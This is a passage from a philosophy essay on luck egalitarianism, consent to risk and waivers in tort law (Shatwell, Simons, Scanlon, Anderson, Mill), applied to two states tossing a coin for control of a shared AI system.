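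### Making the winners share

If nobody is responsible for bad luck, one response is to share the losses it causes. Fleurbaey attributes this idea to Julian Le Grand's *Equity and Choice* (1991). Everyone who takes a certain kind of risk would pay a special tax, and the proceeds would go to the unlucky among them. Smokers who fell ill would get help until they were as well off as the average smoker, and smokers who stayed healthy would pay for it. Each smoker would still bear the average loss from smoking, whether or not they fell ill.

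In Fleurbaey's example, 40% of a population inherit the same unspecified amount, here taken to be $100,000, and the rest inherit nothing. The state first divides the inheritances equally, so everyone has $40,000. Half the population keep the money safe. The other half invest it, and three quarters of them double it to $80,000 while the rest lose everything. If the investors pool their results, every three winners pay $20,000 each to one loser, and all four end with $60,000.

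These figures weaken Dworkin's claim that sharing would end gambling. The investors still finish $20,000 ahead of the cautious, so they have a reason to invest, provided that pooling doesn't make them careless. The claim is correct about Wes and Lena, because their bet creates nothing and pooling would return both to the shares they started with. Fleurbaey acknowledges that such a tax would amount to a prohibition on small-stakes gambling.

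He derives the tax from only one of two standards of fairness, under which people with the same attitude to risk should end up equally well off. Under his other standard, we judge each person's position by how she would have fared had she acted as the most cautious people do. Every investor could have kept $40,000, so the unlucky ones receive nothing more. Dworkin's theory gives almost the same result, but here the reason is that the investors had a safe option, and nobody has to claim that they are responsible for their luck.

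Fleurbaey also argues that we should judge by final outcomes, not prospects. He imagines an observer who already knows how every risk will turn out. This observer would regard Lena's bet as a mistake, and people would welcome her advice. Ordinary observers don't know who will lose, but they do know that one gambler will end up with three times as much as the other, and the better-informed observer would need to know only that to judge the inequality. Dworkin's defenders can reply that every losing bet looks like a mistake to someone who knows the result, even if it was well worth making. Fleurbaey makes an exception for people who love risk so much that they are glad to have played even after they lose. Most gamblers are not like that, and Lena is probably sorry she bet, but she knew before the toss that she would be sorry if she lost.

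### A gamble nobody would refuse

Knight goes further and argues for neutralising all luck, including option luck. On this view, which he calls all-luck egalitarianism, people are due the expected results of their choices. He compares Stephanie, who buys sound shares and loses her home after a freak market crash, with Fiona, who douses her house in flammable liquid and sets it alight. Stephanie's decision had a 1% chance of leaving her homeless and Fiona's had a 99% chance. Neither has a claim to help in the name of equality on Dworkin's view, but on Knight's view Stephanie is due far more than Fiona because her choice could have been expected to turn out well.

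A defender of Dworkin can reply that Stephanie did not have to buy shares. Knight's next example makes this reply much harder to give. Two people, Lucky and Unlucky, can each take a guaranteed 100 units of advantage or a gamble with a 95% chance of 200 and a 5% chance of 100. The gamble cannot leave them worse off than the safe option, so both gamble. Lucky gets 200 and Unlucky gets 100.

This is option luck by Dworkin's definition, since both people foresaw the risk and could have declined it. But his reasons for accepting the results of option luck do not apply. Neither person took a risk that the other refused. Their choice also showed no taste for gambling, because even the most timid person would accept a gamble with no downside. Markovits's answer fails here too, since their choice expresses only a wish for more rather than less. Knight would have them share, which leaves each with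 150.

Knight answers the suggestion that such gambles are a special exception by raising the safe option to 100.01, so that the gambler now has a hundredth of a unit to lose. Nobody would think this makes an unfair inequality fair. If the safe option keeps rising, it will at some point become reasonable to refuse the gamble, but it is hard to believe that a minute increase at that point could take the loser from full compensation to none.

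This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that cases at both ends of the scale are alike. The gamble yields 195 on average. Someone who turns down a guaranteed 195, or even 198, to take it clearly wants the risk, and Dworkin's argument applies to her much as it does to Lena. Compensation could instead shrink gradually as the safe option improves. Knight objects that this would be unfair to keen gamblers. Suppose one has a safe option of 160 and another has one of 150, both would have gambled in either position, and both lose. The second would get more compensation merely because her safe option was worse.

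### What the gambler would have chosen

That objection has less force against a view based on what gamblers wanted instead of what they were offered. Hyams (2017) develops such a view in *When do Risky Choices Justify Inequality?* He thinks earlier writers should have asked separate questions about a choice and its outcome. Suppose walking across a frozen pond reduces a man's expected advantage by 20 because the ice may break. He walks across, the ice breaks, and he ends up 50 worse off than when he started. Hyams attributes 20 of the loss to the man's choice and the other 30 to the ice breaking.

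In Hyams's view, the man should always bear the 20, provided nobody coerced him. Whether he should also bear the 30 depends on whether he would have taken a safe option with the same expected outcome as the walk, if someone had offered him one. If he would have taken it, the inequality that results from the ice breaking is unjustified and egalitarians should correct it. If he would have walked anyway because he enjoys the danger, he should bear the whole 50.

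Wes and Lena pass this test easily. Their bet was even, so it left each one's expected share unchanged, and Lena's entire loss falls into the part that Hyams assigns to luck. But Lena could have kept her share, a safe option with the same expected outcome, and she preferred the bet. Lucky and Unlucky might well fail the test, because most people in their position would have taken a guaranteed 195, which nobody offered them.

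The hypothetical question can also count against someone who had no actual choice. Hyams describes a man who has no alternative to gambling in a casino but loves gambling and would have gone in anyway. Hyams thinks the man should not get his losses back. That seems right about the money, but the man did not agree to gamble. He can still complain that someone forced him into the casino, even if he would have gone in by himself. So Hyams's test is better for deciding whether an inequality should stand than for deciding what a person has consented to.

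Knight points out that views of this sort face a further difficulty when a keen gambler plays a reluctant one. Suppose both take the gamble between 200 and 100, and the keen one wins. On these views, she should keep her 200 because she wanted the risk. The loser did not want it, so the effect of his bad luck should be removed, which would bring him up to an equal share of 150. These claims total 350 units, but there are only 300. Splitting the difference gives her 175 and him 125, and Knight doubts that even this much inequality is fair after a gamble that neither could sensibly refuse.

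### Where the two states stand

Dworkin's first condition, equal starting points, is probably the hardest for A and B to meet. Each paid for half of the AI, but the condition covers everything they own. If A is ten times as rich as B, A could lose the draw and still have a strong economy and the means to build another system, while B, if it lost, might come to depend on A permanently. Dworkin also designed his theory for members of a single society, whose shares would first be made equal by something like an auction. No such auction has taken place among states, so A cannot assume that the background was fair just because the two sides split the cost of the AI.

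The states do meet the condition about foresight, since B's envoys knew what would happen if the coin landed heads. Whether they could have declined depends on what declining would have got them. On the earlier figures (30 for winning, 15 for an even toss and 5 for racing), B does have something to lose by tossing, so the toss is not quite like the gamble that Lucky and Unlucky took. But it would become exactly like it if racing were worth nothing to B. (Martin Sandbu's work on choices without a safe option comes up again with the lifeboat.)

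Some egalitarians would want B to have had a better alternative than a race. Hyams cites the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who holds that inequalities due to luck are fair only if they come from gambles people took when they had a reasonable alternative with a certain, or nearly certain, outcome. Otsuka counts an alternative as reasonable if it is at least as good as the gamble and good enough for a decent life.

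A sensible draw for control will hardly ever meet this condition. The toss makes sense only if halving is worth less than 15 to each state, which makes the safe alternative worse than the gamble. Unless the two options are equally good, only parties who like risk for its own sake or who have made a mistake can meet the condition.

Hyams's test gives much the same result. B is anxious to protect a settled way of life, so it would almost certainly have taken a guarantee of benefits as large as the toss offered on average, had one been available. Those benefits have to be measured in territory, services or money rather than utility, because a party that maximises expected utility is by definition indifferent between a sure 15 and an even chance of 30. B would then be responsible for choosing the toss, which improved its prospects from 5 to 15, but egalitarians would have no reason to let it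 bear the whole loss if the coin landed heads.

A could still invoke Dworkin's point that forced sharing would make the draw unavailable to everyone. This is a strong point when half the control is worth 10. If the states knew that the winner would have to give back half, the toss would be worth 10 to each of them instead of 15, leaving both worse off. But this is an argument only against dividing control. A could keep sole control of the AI and compensate B with money or services. If A gave up 4 and B gained 4, the winner would have 26, the loser would have 4, and each side would still expect 15 before the toss.

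A clause to that effect would work as mutual insurance between the two states. If A offered such a clause and B turned it down, hoping to win everything, B would be in much the same position as Lena after her trip. If A refused to discuss one, B never had any insurance to decline, and A could point only to the fact that B agreed.

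## Two quarrymen and an explosion: what consent to a risk waives

When someone takes a risk, gets hurt and sues, the defendant may reply, "you agreed." Lawyers call this defence *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that nobody wrongs a person who consents. It is a complete defence, so a claimant who consented recovers nothing, however bad the injury. In *Imperial Chemical Industries Ltd v Shatwell* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied it to a man injured in an explosion he had helped to cause.

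George Shatwell and his brother James were qualified shot-firers at a quarry run by ICI, a chemical company. Their job included testing the wiring between detonators by connecting it to an instrument that detects current. For many years nobody thought the test dangerous. Then ICI discovered a slight risk, and regulations made in 1959 required shot-firers to test only from shelter. ICI tried hard to enforce the rule, according to Atiyah (1965) in *Causation, Contributory Negligence and Volenti Non Fit Injuria*. The company arranged a lecture on the danger, issued its own instructions, severely disciplined a man who ignored them, and set up its pay scheme so that shot-firers gained nothing by taking short cuts.

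On the day of the accident, the brothers' wires were too short to reach shelter. A third man went for longer ones and would have been back within minutes. George suggested testing without him and James agreed. A detonator exploded and injured them both.

George sued ICI on the ground that James had wronged him by joining in the test, and that an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit at work. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal ruled for him but halved his damages because of his own carelessness. According to *Consent of Parties and Voluntas Legis* (1966), both courts were reluctant to rule for him but did so because earlier cases seemed to rule out consent as a defence when someone had broken a safety regulation. The House of Lords unanimously rejected the claim.

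They might instead have reduced George's damages further, but Lord Pearce pointed out that shares of blame for one accident must add up to 100%. If George were 80% to blame and recovered 20% of his loss, James would be 20% to blame and could recover 80% of his. Dividing the blame therefore could not leave both men with little, although a finding of consent could leave both with nothing.

The two defences also answer different complaints. If the injured person was careless, the other side owes less, but if he consented, it owes nothing. A would therefore rather argue that B agreed than that B was rash.

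### What the Lords required

George's lawyers argued that he had not fully appreciated the risk. Lord Reid replied that George knew that better-qualified people took it seriously, that the rules forbade the practice, and what an exploding charge could do. If he chose not to believe what he had heard, he could not then claim ignorance.

Besides knowledge of the risk, Lord Pearce required a genuine agreement "free from any kind of pressure", including social pressure, economic pressure and even habit. Lord Hodson observed that an employee who carries on with dangerous work is usually under economic pressure, so it would usually be unjust for the employer to rely on the employee's knowledge of the danger. ICI avoided this problem because the relevant agreement was between George and James. They had equal status, George had made the suggestion, and waiting would have delayed them only a few minutes.

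ICI also had to be free of fault. Lord Reid said that an employer who persistently broke a safety rule could not escape liability on the ground that the injured worker had agreed to waive the breach.

The judges differed over why George's conduct defeated his claim. Atiyah reads most of them as holding that the brothers had implicitly agreed not to sue each other. Lord Reid relied more on the fact that George acted deliberately and with full knowledge of the danger. If the defence rests on agreement, a court has to work out what the agreement covered, but a defence based on deliberate risk-taking can apply even to someone who agreed to nothing, such as a worker who wanders alone into a part of the site he knows to be unsafe.

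Viscount Radcliffe also made an argument that did not need the maxim. The brothers had acted together, so James had done nothing to George that George had not equally done to himself. "Each emerges as the author of his own injury," Radcliffe wrote. The other Lords did not adopt this reasoning, but it fits a coin toss rather well. When A and B sign and toss, A exposes B to the risk of losing no more than B exposes itself, and A runs the same risk. The argument no longer applies once A has won, because A then directs the AI alone.

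### From knowing of a risk to accepting a harm

It is easy to confuse knowing that something might happen with accepting it. A person can know of a risk without choosing to run it, like someone who lives under a flight path and can't afford to move. She can also choose to run a risk without consenting to anyone imposing it on her, and she can consent to someone imposing a risk without consenting to the harm.

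An example from the American legal scholar William Prosser shows how running a risk differs from consenting to someone else imposing it. A pedestrian walks carelessly into a stream of speeding cars. He knows the danger and chooses to face it, but he doesn't give the drivers permission to stop looking out for him and, if anything, is counting on them to look. Simons (2002), in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, compares the pedestrian with a passenger who urges a driver to go faster. The passenger does consent to the risk the driver creates, though presumably not to a broken leg. A patient who agrees to have a leg amputated consents to the injury itself.

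In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg separates harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong done to her. Consent can remove the wrong, but the passenger's leg is still broken. Feinberg also distinguishes strong consent, in which a person asks for the risky act, from weak consent, in which she goes along with someone else's proposal. George gave strong consent and James gave weak consent. Both may be valid, but it is harder for George to say that he was only going along.

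Atiyah thinks the vital fact was that George agreed to the act he later complained of. He contrasts this with *Dann v Hamilton* (1939), in which a woman accepted a lift from a driver who had been drinking. She had agreed to a situation that made careless driving more likely, but had not given the driver permission to be careless.

B agreed to more than George did. The brothers did not plan for anyone to be injured when they tested the detonator, whereas a plan to toss for control includes one side's losing. B consented to losing all control of the AI if the coin landed heads, not merely to a risk of losing it. That consent is a good answer to B's complaint about losing, but a poor one if A later uses the AI to spy on B's citizens. B may have known that A was the kind of state that might do this, but the woman in the car did not waive her claim by knowing that her driver had been drinking.

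### The option that was missing

A person may also consent to a risk that nobody should have asked her to take. Simons, a law professor, discusses this problem using the American doctrine of assumption of risk, which traditionally barred any claim by someone who voluntarily and knowingly faced a danger. He discusses a skater who stays on a rink after noticing that the operator has prepared the ice badly. On the traditional view, the skater accepted the risk by staying, because he could have gone home.

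Simons objects that this leaves out skating on good ice, which the operator had a duty to provide. The skater preferred bad ice to no ice, but he would very likely have preferred good ice to both. His choice shows only how he ranked the options that remained after the operator's mistake. Simons would bar the claim only if the skater had what he calls a full preference, meaning that he preferred the dangerous ice to the safe ice he was owed, perhaps because he belonged to an extreme sports club and wanted somewhere slippery.

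Simons's other main example comes from a 1929 case about the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island on which people tried to stay upright. A man fell and broke his kneecap, and the court refused him damages. Simons imagines that the belt had malfunctioned and was running at twice its usual speed. Someone who stepped on because the faster belt looked like more fun would have no claim, since consent can count even when it is foolish.

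George's case seems to pass this test, although the Lords did not use it. He was owed the option of testing from shelter and would soon have had it, but he preferred to test in the open immediately. His case would have been different if ICI had kept no long wires and told the brothers to test in the open or go home.

In the earlier example, an even toss was worth 15 to each state and racing was worth 5. Suppose half the AI is worth 20 to B, A refuses to divide it, and B signs because 15 is better than 5. If B was entitled to half because it had paid for half, its signature shows only that it preferred the toss to a race, not that it preferred the toss to its half. On Simons's account, B therefore keeps its complaint about A's refusal. If half the AI is worth only 10 to B, B prefers the toss even to the half it was owed, so it loses that complaint.

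So signing the same agreement can waive a complaint in one case but not in the other. Much depends on what B was entitled to, which the agreement doesn't settle. For the skater, the law of negligence settles it. In *Assumption of Risk*, James (1968) reports the earlier scholar Francis Bohlen's similar view that reasonably accepting a risk defeats a claim only if the defendant had a legal right to offer the plaintiff that risk. No comparable body of law sets out what one state owes another when they share an AI. B would have to argue that A owed it a division of control, or at least some protection if B lost the draw, and A could deny this while accepting everything Simons says about consent.

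A might reply that it could have walked away, and that anyone who may refuse a deal may set its terms. Simons thinks this is sometimes nearly right. His example is a motorist stranded on a deserted road in bad weather who asks a drunk driver for a lift. The motorist would much rather have a sober driver, so he does not fully prefer the risk, yet it seems wrong to let him sue if they crash. Simons's two main reasons are that the driver could have refused without breaching any duty to him, and that the motorist asked for the lift and was its main beneficiary. The first is not enough alone. A doctor may be free to turn a patient away, but it does not follow that she may treat him on condition that he accepts negligent care.

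A is not much like the driver, because it joined the toss for an even chance of controlling the whole AI, not as a favour to B. But mutual benefit can also help A. In a later work, *Exploring the Relationship between Consent, Assumption of Risk, and Victim Negligence* (2013), Simons argues that courts are right to accept consent as a defence more often than assumption of risk, because in typical cases of consent both parties benefit or the defendant justifiably relies on the other's assent. Here both parties benefited, and A staked its share because B had agreed to do the same. If B could reopen the terms after losing, A would have faced a risk that B had avoided.

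Full preference is also hard to prove. A court would have to establish what the skater would have chosen if the operator had offered good ice, and a loser has every reason to say afterwards that she wanted something safer. Proof is harder still if she concealed her preference at the time. Suppose B's envoys privately wanted half the AI but told A that they preferred the toss, so as not to look weak. We could hardly blame A for believing them. Simons (2026), in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, treats apparent consent as a separate defence to intentional wrongs such as battery, available when the defendant reasonably but perhaps mistakenly believes that the other person consents. The same reasoning would protect A, unless A had refused to discuss a division and so knew why B never asked again.

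Another objection is that the test is unnecessary. Stephen Sugarman, another law professor, describes an expert hang-glider pilot who would have refused a safety cage. The maker's failure to offer one made no difference to him, so Sugarman sees no need to talk about consent. Simons answers with two Floppers side by side, one of them running at double speed because of the owner's negligence. A rider who picks the fast one and falls would not have fallen if the owner had taken care, so the negligence did cause his injury. Only his preference for the faster ride explains why he has no claim.

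Simons is nonetheless undecided about whether courts should adopt his test as a formal defence, partly because they might gradually widen it into the old doctrine. He thinks it may be most useful for showing what was wrong with that doctrine. But Dorfman (2013) argues in *Assumption of Risk, After All* that the main objections to the doctrine are misplaced or overblown, and that a version with liberal-egalitarian foundations is worth keeping. Still, the old doctrine gave harsh results in some workplaces. In a Massachusetts case of 1900 that Simons cites, a worker complained that a rack of hatchets above him was unsafe. His employer told him to use the racks or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and the court held that he had accepted the risk.

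### Why a choice should matter at all

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers two explanations of how a choice like this could count against the person who made it. On the forfeiture view, the worker has no complaint about his injury because he chose to stay, knowing that he could have left. On the value-of-choice view, which Scanlon prefers, an opportunity to choose is valuable because it helps a person get what she wants and avoid what she fears, and other people can provide it. Her complaint depends on whether they gave her good enough conditions to choose in. If they did, they had done what they owed her, even if things went badly.

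In Scanlon's example, a city must move hazardous waste away from a residential area. Moving it will release some dangerous chemicals, but leaving it would be worse. The officials put up fences, take care with the waste and warn residents to keep away. One resident hears the warning, goes to look out of curiosity and damages her lungs. On the forfeiture view, she has no complaint because she decided to go. Scanlon points instead to everything the city did to protect her, including the fences and the warning, which gave her an easy way to stay safe. Her decision matters because she made it in those conditions.

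The views lead to different conclusions if the city puts up no fence and tells residents that the only way to avoid the chemicals is to leave their homes for a month at their own expense. A resident who stays has made a choice, and if choice is enough, she has forfeited her complaint. On the value-of-choice view, she can still object because the option the city gave her was of little use to her.

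They can also differ over someone who made no choice. Suppose the city does all it reasonably can to protect a resident, but the warning never reaches her. She has forfeited nothing, yet on the value-of-choice view she may have no complaint against the city, like the woman who went to look. Many people will feel that the two women differ more than this. A defender of Scanlon can reply that we judge the curious woman's conduct differently but need not think the city owed her less.

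We can make the forfeiture view less harsh by requiring a free and informed choice, as the Lords did in *Shatwell*. But then we must explain why freedom and information matter, and the natural answer is that a choice without them does little for the person who makes it. That is close to Scanlon's view. It also explains a detail that puzzled Atiyah, who noted that ICI's pay scheme could hardly have been relevant unless the judges were concerned with moral fault. If the conditions in which George chose are what matter, it is relevant that ICI had not paid him to hurry.

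A loser may have been offered only bad terms. In an earlier example, A proposed a draw that B would win one time in five. This was worth 6 to B, against 5 for a race, so B had reason to sign. On the forfeiture view, B has no complaint about losing, because it could have refused. On the value-of-choice view, B can still object that A should have offered better terms. B had a real choice and made it sensibly, but the chance to accept A's offer improved B's prospects by only 1, while A expected 24 from the draw, so the choice gave B very little protection.

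Scanlon's view does not show that A owed B something better. City officials have a duty to protect residents, and two states bargaining over a machine may owe each other less. But the view does remove one of A's replies. If A owed B decent terms, A cannot discharge that duty by pointing out that B accepted bad ones. (Whether threats or desperation can undo the agreement altogether is a question for the lifeboat and the cave.)

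### Waivers that the law refuses

English judges had rejected the reasoning of the hatchet case nine years before it was decided. In *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891), a man drilled rock for a railway contractor while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew about the danger and kept working, and a stone fell on him. As Atiyah explains, the House of Lords held that knowing the dangers of a job does not by itself show that an employee agreed to bear the risk of his employer's negligence. The rule protects workers by stopping courts from treating their need for wages as consent.

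The Court of Appeal went further in *Bowater v Rowley Regis Corporation* (1944). The corporation had ordered a dustman, over his protests, to take out a horse that both sides knew was dangerous. Lord Justice Scott said that nobody is truly willing unless his mind is free of "any feeling of constraint". That was humane to the dustman, but it is too strict as a general test of consent. Almost everyone who signs an important agreement feels some constraint, and two states hoping to avoid a race certainly would.

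These decisions concern when a court may infer consent, but other rules void even a waiver that someone plainly gave. If George had agreed with ICI, instead of with James, that he would have no claim for James's negligence, a 1948 statute would have made the agreement void. Lord Donovan explained a similar distinction, about statutory safety duties, on the ground that two workmen bargain as equals, while an employer can usually get a worker to sign. On this reasoning, the rule protects the weaker party from a term he could not realistically have refused.

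Lord Pearce held that an employer who neglects precautions required by Parliament may not rely on any agreement that the worker will bear the loss. Viscount Radcliffe added that people should generally not be able to give up a statutory protection when upholding the duty also benefits the public. Here the rule protects more people than the worker who signs a waiver, since an employer who could buy waivers from some workers would have less reason to make the quarry safe for the others. *Consent of Parties and Voluntas Legis* gives the contrasting example of a statute that requires someone to pay an annuity to one named person. She might be allowed to release the payer, because the duty exists for her benefit alone.

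Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applied a similar restriction well beyond the workplace, and since 2015 the Consumer Rights Act has done the same job for private customers. A business cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and a customer's agreement to such a term does not by itself show that she accepted the risk. American courts are more willing to enforce these waivers. Simons notes that a member of a private health club can validly sign away her right to sue over negligence, even if she is unaware of the particular danger that later injures her. But courts there are less likely to uphold waivers for essential services such as medical care, or for reckless or intentional harm. (Contracts to give up all one's liberty come up with the uninsured driver.)

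None of these rules stops people from doing dangerous things. Under the Consumer Rights Act, a customer can still jump out of an aeroplane, but the company that packs her parachute cannot use a waiver to avoid paying for its own carelessness. An agreement between A and B could be treated the same way. B would be bound by the toss and have to let A's aims govern the AI, but a clause waiving every claim over what A might later do with it would have no effect. A could not reasonably say that this cheated it of what it had won, unless it had counted on being free to harm B.

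## The uninsured driver: can a choice justify losing everything?

Even if B must abide by the toss and keeps its claims against later abuse, it is left with no share of the AI and no say over it. The size of that loss may matter in itself. Someone can freely take a risk, knowing the odds, and end up so badly off that "you chose this" seems a poor answer to their complaint.

*What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson 1999) gives the best-known example. An uninsured driver makes a careless illegal turn and hits another car. Witnesses tell the police he was at fault, and the police tell the ambulance crew. When the crew members find he has no insurance, they leave him to die at the roadside.

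Anderson is criticizing luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck, though people may be worse off through their own choices. Her example is directed at Eric Rakowski, whose *Equal Justice* (1991) applies Dworkin's idea of option luck more strictly than most. On Rakowski's view, she argues, the crew does the driver no injustice, because he could have foreseen the risk and insured against it. The problem remains even if crews should treat everyone first and settle the blame later, because Anderson also considers the driver in a hospital, on a respirator, after a court has found him at fault. On the strict view, he still has no claim of justice to further care.

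### What exactly is too harsh?

Knight (2015) sets out the argument in *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection*. No plausible theory of justice abandons people to severely harmful outcomes, but luck egalitarianism does, so it is not a plausible theory of justice. This leaves open why abandoning them is wrong. Albertsen and Nielsen (2020), in *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?*, find four answers in the literature, two of which are simply that the verdict offends our intuitions and that the outcome is very bad.

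A more exact answer is that the loss is out of proportion to the choice. Fleurbaey argued this in 1995 using the example of Bert, a motorcyclist who owns a helmet but likes the wind in his hair. Bert ignores his mother's warning, rides without the helmet and crashes through his own carelessness. He has no insurance and will die without an operation he can't afford. Fleurbaey accepts that Bert is fully responsible for his injury, but objects to how much Bert stands to lose for such a mistake. He points out that society gives medical care even to injured criminals.

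Some invented figures show how large the disproportion can be. Suppose that one in 100,000 rides without a helmet leads to an operation like Bert's, and that the operation costs $100,000. Each such ride then adds an average of $1 to the nation's medical bills. Under the strict view, Bert may be left to die for taking that risk with other people's money.

Albertsen and Nielsen read Anderson as making a different complaint. Egalitarians generally hold that a state must treat every citizen with equal concern and respect, and she thinks that abandoning the driver fails to do so, however likely the crash was. Albertsen and Nielsen separate the two complaints with the case of Bullet Bob, who plays Russian roulette for a living with bullets so thin that they are more likely to maim than to kill. Bob's eventual injuries are predictable and in proportion to the risks he took, so Fleurbaey's argument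 gives no reason to give him medical care, but Anderson's still might.

B's position lies between Bert's and Bob's. B could expect 15 on average from the toss and got 0, but it knew that 0 was as likely as 30. It can say that it lost a great deal through bad luck, but it can hardly say that the result was improbable. If B has a strong complaint about the size of its loss, that complaint is probably closer to Anderson's than to Fleurbaey's.

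### Ways to save the driver

The obvious remedy is to make everyone buy insurance, but the state needs a justification for forcing them. According to Anderson, luck egalitarians can only answer that people need protection from their own folly, which amounts to telling citizens that they are too stupid to run their lives. She doesn't mind seat-belt laws, since the liberty they restrict is trivial, but she thinks people deserve a more dignified explanation for compulsory social insurance.

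One such explanation is that people who don't insure are free-riding. If the community will pay for the driver's treatment anyway, his failure to insure passes the bill to everyone else. This explanation isn't insulting, but it assumes that the community will treat him. A community prepared to leave him at the roadside would have no bill to pass on, so free-riding cannot explain why it should treat him. *May a Government Mandate more Comprehensive Health Insurance than Citizens Want* (Voorhoeve 2017) adds that compulsory insurance helps to secure public goods of social equality. That may well be right, but this reason concerns how citizens should live together, and a strict option-luck view does not itself provide it. Compulsory insurance is a good policy, but the option-luck view does little to justify it.

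Another reply is to guarantee everyone a minimum. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who defend such a minimum usually think that everyone is entitled to it whatever they choose, and some luck egalitarians would let choices determine only what people have above it. Knight objects that giving the minimum absolute priority can require far too great a sacrifice. Suppose 100 units is enough for a decent life and two people's choices have left them with 200 and 99.9. Absolute priority would favour moving both to 100, which takes 100 units from one person to give the other a tenth of a unit.

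These numbers count against absolute priority, but a guarantee could allow exceptions when meeting it would require an extreme sacrifice, and the driver falls short of the minimum by much more than a tenth of a unit. Knight's other objection is harder to avoid. If the minimum comes first, luck egalitarianism no longer decides what happens to the people who have lost most. So this reply saves the driver by giving up the option-luck view in the cases that raised the problem, while keeping it for smaller losses.

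Kok-Chor Tan tries to defend the view by limiting its scope. He holds that distributive justice compares people whose basic needs are already met, and that below that level a duty of humanity applies. The ambulance crew must then help the driver, though not because equality requires it. Knight finds it implausible that a state that denies a citizen cheap, life-saving treatment is inhumane but not unjust. He also doubts that a state could rightly tax people for something that justice doesn't require. A duty of humanity can be strict, but if it is a duty to do good rather than a duty owed to the driver, it is also unclear that he in particular may complain when nobody comes.

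The most promising reply is to question whether a choice alone determines what the chooser must bear. Serena Olsaretti argues that a theory of responsibility also needs a "principle of stakes", which sets the consequences that a responsible person must bear. Albertsen and Nielsen illustrate this with Zofia Stemplowska's example of people who arrive late for work through their own fault. An employer could dismiss them, dock their pay or make them work twice the minutes they missed. Each policy holds them responsible, but their lateness alone doesn't determine which one the employer should use. Similarly, a state could hold Bert responsible by fining him and still pay for his operation.

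In *The Harshness Objection* (2007), Kristin Voigt concludes that critics have overstated their case against luck egalitarians. She is probably right if luck egalitarians can decide how much someone should lose by making a risky choice. Under Knight's all-luck egalitarianism, people should get the expected result of their choices. Bert would get almost everything back, because riding without a helmet usually ends safely, whereas Bullet Bob would get very little. In *Egalitarian Justice and Expected Value*, Knight argues that the whole community should cover such losses, not only the lucky risk-takers, since a bad year can ruin most risk-takers at once.

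A principle of stakes keeps the idea that choices should affect what people have, but drops the idea that people must bear whatever follows from their choices. Whether this defends the option-luck view or abandons it depends on why we set the stakes where we do. If we set them so that nobody ends up destitute, our reason presumably comes from what people owe each other as equals. Albertsen and Nielsen accept this, and think luck egalitarians must either build equal respect into the stakes or explain why abandoning the driver is compatible with equal respect. *The Harshness Objection is Not (too) Harsh for Luck Egalitarianism* (2022) replies that a luck egalitarian account of equal treatment already rules out the harshest policies. If so, that account is what protects the driver.

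A can accept all of this and still resist B's complaint. Nobody agreed on what consequences Bert should bear for his ride, so the state has to decide. But A and B set their own stakes in writing. B therefore needs to show that some stakes cannot be set even by agreement.

### A contract to become a slave

Suppose the driver had made an agreement too, signing a card in return for lower taxes that told ambulance crews to leave him if he ever crashed through his own fault. Now he is lying in the road, begging for help. A crew that drove past could truthfully say he had agreed, yet most people would think it should stop. We are troubled partly because he will die, but also because a decision he made years ago has taken away his right to ask for anything now.

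The driver on the card has lost standing as well as goods, and money cannot always make up for a loss of standing. Anderson notes that, on the strict view, a post office would have to admit the guide dogs of people born blind but could justly turn away those of drivers blinded in crashes they had caused. An insurance payment would not change that. Go (2021), in *Two-Level Luck Egalitarianism*, suggests that if compulsory insurance fails to answer objections about discrimination, this is a sign that resources alone cannot neutralise the effects of discrimination.

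In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed the most extreme loss of standing, selling oneself into slavery. Mill thought society should not interfere with an adult's choices for her own good, but he also thought courts should refuse to enforce such a contract. He argued that we normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what he chose desirable or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself gives up every later choice in a single act, so the fact that he remains a slave is no evidence that he can bear it. Enforcing the contract would defeat the purpose of letting him choose, and Mill denied that the principle of freedom could require a man to be "free not to be free".

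The obvious objection is that this overrides a free choice. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), held that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Someone might have an excellent reason to do it, such as paying for his child's operation, and if courts won't enforce the contract, nobody will pay him for it. Mill's argument also seems to rule out choices that Mill would have allowed, such as a mountaineer's decision to attempt a deadly climb, which may end all her later choices.

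Part of the answer is that refusing to enforce a contract differs from forbidding it. The man may serve his master for as long as he likes, and the court only refuses to force him back if he stops. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000) argued that a court may refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract to avoid helping one person exploit another, without judging what is good for either. This answers the charge of paternalism, but the father still can't raise the money.

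Feinberg gave a more cautious reply in "Legal Paternalism" (1971). He argued that a state may reasonably refuse to enforce any slavery contract, because checking that the person chose freely would be difficult and a mistake would be terrible. He thus conceded that a fully voluntary slavery contract might be binding in principle.

A bolder reply appeals to the master's duties. Albertsen and Nielsen quote Anderson's remark that inalienable rights rest on what others are obliged to do, not on the interests of the person who holds them. If the master has a duty not to own anyone, perhaps the slave's consent cannot release him from it. Someone who thinks consent can release a person from any duty owed to the consenting party will object that this assumes what it needs to prove. But the reply does explain why the mountaineer is different, since she risks her life without giving anyone else the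 right to control it.

Mill doubted that any agreement, not just a contract of slavery, should leave a person with no freedom at all to withdraw, unless it concerned money or things worth money. A would no doubt call the toss an agreement about valuable property, and that seems right if the AI is one useful machine among many, since B still has its land, laws and army. But if the AI runs both economies and only A may instruct it, B's parliament can still pass laws, but they will decide very little. The closer the toss comes to this second case, the better Mill's argument fits B. However, B's envoys, unlike Mill's slave, are signing away other people's freedom as well as their own.

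### Terms that the loser could not keep

Mill's argument concerns what courts should enforce. John Rawls raised a problem about whether people could honestly make such an agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where none of them knows her own class, talents or religion. Because their choice is final, Rawls argues, each must ask whether she could keep the agreement if she turned out to be among those who fared worst under it. If she could not, she would not be agreeing in good faith. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping an agreement under such conditions the strains of commitment.

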